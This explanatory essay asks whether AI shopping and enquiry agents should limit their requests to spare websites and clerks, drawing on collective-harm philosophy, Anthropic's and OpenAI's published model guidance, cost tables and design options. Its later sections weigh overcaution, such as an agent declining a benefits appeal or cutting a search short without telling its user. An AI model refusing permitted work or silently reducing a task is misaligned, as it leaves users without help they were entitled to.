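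Millard-Ball sees an advantage in charging self-driving cars early, because a charge should meet less opposition while hardly anyone owns one. Early proposals can still fail, as the bill in Washington did, although its charge was only one part of a much wider set of measures.

Charging is even harder when the activity crosses borders. A city can charge for the use of its own streets, but an agent in one country can send requests to websites and public offices in many others. Naito warns that if one country makes it harder to file patents, applicants may move to countries that don't. A website can refuse foreign agents that don't pay, if it can recognise them, but a small publisher has little chance of collecting money from an overseas company that has already copied its pages.

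## Whether an agent should weigh the aggregate effect of its tasks

Suppose someone asks an AI agent for the lowest price on a kettle, and the agent checks 200 shops and saves them about a dollar. The agent has followed the user's wishes and broken no rule, and none of the shops would notice one more request. But if a million people do the same on the same day, the shops' websites receive 200 million requests and may slow down for everybody. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the term "system-level alignment failure" for individually harmless actions that add up to an avoidable harm. A developer who tests a model one response at a time would miss this kind of failure.

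Prices and rules could limit the total number of requests that agents send, but many websites and public offices have neither. Until they do, someone on the sending side has to decide whether to send fewer.

### Three answers

One answer is that the agent should serve its user within the rules, just as a lawyer doesn't drop a client's case because the court is busy. A service's operators can see how crowded it is and can charge or limit its users. An agent that holds back on its own judgement is harder to predict and may treat two people with the same request differently. OpenAI leans towards this answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "faithfulness to human intent is the foundation" of its approach, although OpenAI also wants its models to minimise harm.

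Another answer is that the agent should count the burdens it places on other people, including its share of the combined burden from many agents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Unlike the contractor, an agent has no written code to consult on how many shops it may query, so it would have to work out for itself what a considerate person would do.

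The remaining answer is that the developer should decide, because one model's habit is in effect a policy that its copies carry out millions of times. A developer can measure how many requests its agents send, test a different habit and introduce it for every user at once. Askell and colleagues give some support to this view too, writing that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They also want Claude to give weight to Anthropic's guidelines, partly because the company can see patterns across many conversations.

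### Whether one request makes a difference

Philosophers were arguing about small contributions to large harms long before AI agents existed. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a fuel-inefficient car for fun. Climate change will happen with or without this drive, and the drive could not cause it alone. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that heavy rain is about to flood.

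Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that joining in a harm can be wrong even if it makes no difference. If three people are enough to push an occupied car off a cliff and five are already pushing, a sixth still does wrong by helping. But he thinks the Sunday driver's case is different because, unlike the sixth person, the driver doesn't intend harm or do anything unusual. He concludes that climate change is a problem for governments, and that individuals should press them to act. By the same reasoning, an agent may query all 200 shops, and regulators or the shops themselves should deal with the total effect.

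Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is part of a set of acts that together harm people, even if no one can feel the effect of that act alone. He imagined 1,000 torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of 1,000 victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, yet each can truthfully say that he made no victim feel any worse. Parfit thought that each torturer clearly acts wrongly. He also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the outcome affects many people or when people take the risk many times.

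Shelly Kagan developed the point about chances in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order of 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered.

The same calculation works for a website. Suppose a shop pays $10 a day for extra computing each time its daily traffic grows by 100,000 requests. One request has a 1-in-100,000 chance of adding the $10 charge, so its expected cost is 0.01 cents. An agent could count that amount without knowing whether its own request would add the charge.

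Mark Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold food and managers order by habit, so a buyer may have good reason to think that one purchase will change nothing. The average effect of a purchase is then a poor guide to the expected effect of that one. Websites have slack too, so an agent that queries a shop's site at three in the morning, when the servers are mostly idle, is very unlikely to cause the shop to buy more capacity.

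Even with slack, the shop still bears the total cost of the requests. If requests at night cost it nothing, those that arrive during a sale must cost more than average. Budolfson's objection is therefore a good reason to count different costs at different times, but a weaker reason to count no cost at all, at least when the agent can't tell a quiet hour from a busy one.

In her 2012 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky rejects his assumption that there is always a trigger. She argues that some harms have no sharp boundary, so there may be no single act that turns an acceptable outcome into a bad one. If no single request ever makes a website feel slow, an agent cannot assess its request by multiplying a small chance of triggering the slowdown by the size of the harm. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she offers another reason to hold back. An act can help to prevent a harm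 even if it makes no difference by itself, as long as the outcome is still open and could depend on how many people act that way. An agent would then have a reason to limit its requests to a website that might still cope, but not to one that is certain to crash whatever the agent does.

This debate matters most for roads and servers, where one more user may have no noticeable effect, and much less when a person has to read what the agent sends. A clerk who spends five minutes on a letter loses those five minutes whether or not anybody else writes. An agent that holds the ordinary view that other people's time has value can recognize that loss without a theory of collective harm.

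### When the choices are copies of one decision

Sinnott-Armstrong's driver decides only about his own car, and his choice doesn't affect whether other people drive. But a developer that trains an agent to check every shop decides for all the agent's users, so the effect of its decision is the combined effect of all those checks.

Suppose a million users a day ask a developer's agent for a price, and the developer changes the agent to check 20 shops instead of 200. The shops receive 180 million fewer requests a day, or 900,000 fewer each if the agents spread their requests evenly. Slack might hide the effect of one request, but 900,000 is nine times the amount that leads the shop in the example to buy more capacity. The shop can also measure the difference in requests before and after the change, so nobody needs to identify which request led it to buy capacity. The objections of Budolfson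 and Nefsky therefore have much less force against the developer than against a single shopper.

The answer is less clear for a single running copy of the agent, because decision theorists disagree about whether it should choose as if deciding for every copy that reasons the same way. Those who count only what an act causes say it should not, since the other copies will carry on even if this one holds back. Others say it should, because a copy that decides to query every shop can infer that the rest are doing so too. The developer can ignore this dispute, because training causes the behaviour of every copy.

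Leaving this decision to each copy's judgement is also risky, because the copies may all hold back at once, much as nearly all the copies of one model avoided the same road in the traffic experiment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. In the best-known passage on aggregate effects, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. They think Claude should probably answer this question, because most of the users are probably curious or worried about safety and the information is easy to find. For some requests, they want Claude to refuse even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer.

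The exercise deals with senders who have different intentions. In the kettle example, all 1,000 senders have the same harmless intention, and the trouble comes from the 200,000 requests their agents make by checking 200 shops each. The exercise could easily be extended to cover this, but Askell and colleagues don't do so in the passage. They do consider combined effects when they discuss opinions. They warn that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging each of them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

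Several other parts of the constitution bear on the kettle search:

- Claude should consider the interests of people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing their interests.
- Claude should meet a higher standard in what it does on its own initiative than in what a user explicitly asks for. A user who asks for the lowest price hasn't asked for 200 requests, so the number is mostly Claude's own choice.
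- In judging a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and widespread it is, and what difference Claude's own action makes.

The last of these depends on what counts as the action. One request to one shop makes almost no difference, but the habit of querying every shop could make a large one. The comparison with policies suggests that Askell and colleagues would look at the habit, but their list of factors doesn't mention harms that arise only from many harmless acts. They expect to publish more detailed guidance on agents later.

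OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America, minimising harm includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the people affected and following social norms. A norm against bombarding a small website with requests could fit under either heading. But an overloaded website is a foreseeable consequence of a million searches and hardly of one, and "foreseeable consequences" doesn't specify whether the model should consider a single search or the total.

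OpenAI also has a principle about side effects, meaning consequences of an action besides the one the user wanted. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October revision, says the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The previous year's version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit damage when a model makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. An agent that queries 200 shops hasn't made a mistake in this sense, because each request works as intended.

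The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision also moved the principle from the root level, reserved for the Spec's own highest rules, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, although he consulted an AI model whose answer was that it made no practical difference. Users are well placed to accept side effects on their own files, but they have much less standing to accept side effects on a stranger's website, and little reason to refuse them.

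OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models may not behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Neither company seems to have trained its models yet to be especially considerate of websites. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, no AI service waited and tried again when a server asked for a ten-second pause.

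### Two hundred shops to save a dollar

To compare the three answers, suppose that prices for the kettle are spread evenly over a range of $2. An agent that picks one shop at random pays the middle price on average. If it checks *n* shops and buys from the cheapest, its expected saving in dollars is

saving = (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Checking 200 shops saves 99 cents, but the first 20 account for 90 cents of that. The other 180 requests add only about 9 cents in total, and the 200th adds 0.005 cents.

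An agent that ignores costs will check all 200 shops, but one that counts the cost to others should stop when the next request would cost them more than it would save its user. The table shows where that happens. It includes only the cost of handling the requests, and the user has to contact one shop in any case.

| Assumed cost to others per request | Shops checked | User's saving | Total cost to others |
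|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 200 | 99 cents | – |
| 0.01 cents, a cheap reply from a server | 140 | 99 cents | 1.4 cents |
| 0.1 cents | 44 | 96 cents | 4.4 cents |
| 1 cent | 13 | 86 cents | 13 cents |
| 18 cents, half a minute of a clerk's time | 2 | 33 cents | 36 cents |

If each enquiry costs 0.01 cents, as in the website example, the agent drops only 60 shops, and its user loses less than half a cent. If a clerk has to answer each enquiry, the agent should ask just two shops. The agent's best choice therefore depends mainly on whether a person or a machine replies.

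The user's own costs can matter more than anyone else's. If each shop's page is 2,000 tokens long and tokens cost 68 cents per million, the average price American businesses paid in September, reading a page costs about 0.14 cents. At that price, an agent that weighed only its user's interests would stop after 37 shops. A user with a flat monthly subscription doesn't pay for each page, so this limit doesn't apply, even though the computing still costs money.

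Asking "what if every agent did this?" doesn't change how many shops an agent should check, as long as each request costs the same amount. A million searches bring a million times the benefit and cost of one, so the best number of shops stays at 140. A large total isn't necessarily harmful. If the developer in the earlier example cut its agents from 200 shops to 20, the shops would save $18,000 a day in computing, but users would save about $85,000 a day less.

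The rule matters when crowding makes requests more likely to fail. Suppose each shop's website stops working properly above 100,000 requests a day, and the shops can't add capacity in time. Together, the 200 shops can handle 20 million requests a day, or 20 for each of the million users. If every agent stops at 20 shops, the websites keep working and each user still saves 90 cents. If every agent tries all 200, each shop receives a million requests, ten times as many as it can handle, and most users may get no price.

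The agents also have to choose different shops. If they all check the first 20 in a search engine's results, those 20 receive a million requests each and the other 180 receive none. So the agents need to agree on how many shops to check and pick them at random, or follow some other rule that spreads out the requests.

The rule is easy to misuse if it allows only a yes or no answer. If the websites would crash when every agent checked 200 shops, it doesn't follow that no agent should check any. By the same reasoning, nobody should become a dentist because it would be bad if everyone did. It is more useful to ask how many requests each agent should make if all agents made the same number, and the answer depends on how many agents there are. With 10,000 users instead of a million, each shop would receive at most 10,000 requests, and all the websites could handle the traffic.

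An agent that weighs its effects on others should count the clerk's time and the load on the server, but not the profit that the more expensive shop loses. Comparing prices pushes shops to lower them, and a shopper's agent isn't supposed to represent the shop. If the agent gave the shop's loss equal weight, it would see little point in comparing prices, because for society as a whole much of the user's saving is only a transfer from the shop.

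### Objections to restraint

An agent usually can't see the total it is adding to. It doesn't know how many others are querying the same shop, how many people have written to the same benefits office this week, or what their requests are worth. Even its developer sees only the traffic from its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, concludes that when agents from many organisations meet on the open internet, failures appear at the scale of the whole agent population and are increasingly beyond any one organisation's control.

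An agent can respond to the combined load on a service without measuring it, as computers on the internet do. In 1986 the early internet became so congested that the speed between two sites in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson described the remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). Each computer gradually sends faster until some of its data goes missing, which it treats as a sign of congestion, and then sharply cuts its speed. Computers still use descendants of this method. An agent could likewise slow down when a website responds slowly or returns a message to wait. This works less well for a public office, which may show no sign of strain until its replies arrive months late.

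Another objection is that other agents will take advantage of one that holds back. Suppose a developer with 30% of all shopping agents cuts its requests by 90%. Total requests fall by 27% if the other developers change nothing, but by less if their agents use the freed capacity. The first developer's users get slightly worse prices, and some may switch to a competitor.

How serious this problem is depends on how much users lose when their agents hold back. Checking 20 shops instead of 200 costs the kettle buyer about 9 cents, which few people would notice. Jacobson's method survives for a similar reason. A computer that ignored it could take more than its share of bandwidth, but the method is built into most computers and few people remove it. When people compete for something scarce, such as concert tickets or a job, a user whose agent holds back could miss out entirely. Developers can't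 expect users to accept that, so those cases need a limit that applies to everyone.

Critics may also call it paternalistic for an agent to second-guess its user. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model may undermine people's control if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". But paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and an agent that spares a website acts for the good of others, as does a taxi driver who refuses to block a junction for a passenger in a hurry.

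The better version of this complaint is about loyalty and openness. A user who believes the agent has checked everywhere will feel cheated to learn that it stopped at 20 shops to protect somebody else's server. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to give people a watered-down version of a task without telling them why. The agent would meet that standard with a short note saying that it checked 20 of 200 shops and offering to check more.

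Choosing how many requests to make is also different from judging whether the user's purpose deserves them. An agent that declined to help with a benefits appeal because the courts are busy would be weighing a poor person's income against a judge's workload, with little knowledge of either. Courts have procedures for weighing claims, and an AI model working for one side has no authority to do it for them. The agent can still help the court by keeping the appeal short and accurate, which usually helps the user too.

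Too much caution can also destroy more value than it protects. Suppose an agent assumes that each enquiry costs a shop 18 cents, when a server answers it for 0.01 cents. The agent stops after contacting two shops, which saves the other shops about 1.4 cents but loses its user 65 cents. The opposite mistake is much worse. If the agent assumes a server will answer but a clerk does, it sends 138 extra enquiries, which use almost $25 of clerks' time to save its user the same 65 cents.

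An agent that can tell whether a person will have to read its message could avoid most of both losses, even if its other estimates were poor. It could send requests freely to machines but limit those it sends to people. This distinction is imperfect because a contact form may lead to an automatic reply or to an employee, and a small charity's server may struggle with traffic that a large shop's server could easily handle. Still, whether a person will have to read a message is much easier to judge than the total number of requests in the world.

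### Designs that reduce the load

A developer can build restraint into an agent in several ways that don't require it to reason about ethics during a search.

| Design | Effect on the kettle search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 20 requests | 90% fewer requests, and the user loses about 9 cents | Ignores how much is at stake |
| Stopping rule based on an assumed cost | Between 2 and 140 requests, depending on the cost | Only as good as the assumed cost |
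| Caching, or reusing stored copies of pages | Many users share one request | Prices may be out of date |
| Batching, or combining several questions in one request | One request per shop for a whole shopping list | Doesn't reduce reading time if a person replies |
| Asking the user | The user decides whether to continue | Takes up the user's attention |

A fixed budget is simple and easy to check, but it suits some tasks badly. If the agent were buying something whose price varied by $200 instead of $2, stopping at 20 shops would cost the user about $8.50 and save others only 18 cents, even if each request cost them 0.1 cents. A stopping rule adjusts automatically, because each request is worth more when prices vary more. When the spread in prices is four times as wide, the best number of requests roughly doubles.

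Caching can reduce requests far more than restraint can when many people want the same thing. If the developer stores each shop's price for half an hour, 200 shops need at most 9,600 requests a day for one kettle, however many people ask about it. Without caching, a million users' agents would make 200 million requests if each checked every shop. Caching also doesn't require users to settle for fewer shops. But if those million users want 10,000 different products, the limit rises to 96 million requests, so caching might save only about half. It also can't help with pages that differ for each user, such as the status of a benefit claim.

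Batching works best when the receiver designs for it. For example, a shop could publish all its prices in one file, which agents could download at night when the servers are quiet. Sending a clerk 20 questions in one message saves some opening and filing, but the clerk still has to answer all 20. Batching can also give people more work if it leads agents to add questions that nobody would have sent separately.

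Asking the user can cost more than it is worth. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, a question that takes 18 seconds to read and answer costs 10 cents, which is more than the 9 cents that the remaining 180 shops would save. Askell and colleagues include unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks among the faults they want Claude to avoid. A user could instead set a standing preference once, but most people would have little reason to choose restraint because the benefits go to others.

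It makes more sense for an agent to question the user before it contacts people. Suppose it has drafted enquiries to 40 tradespeople about a leaking roof. If it asked which five to contact first, answering would take the user about a minute, worth about 33 cents, and could save the other 35 tradespeople several minutes each. It would also restore a little of the effort that used to limit such requests, at the point where an extra one burdens other people most.
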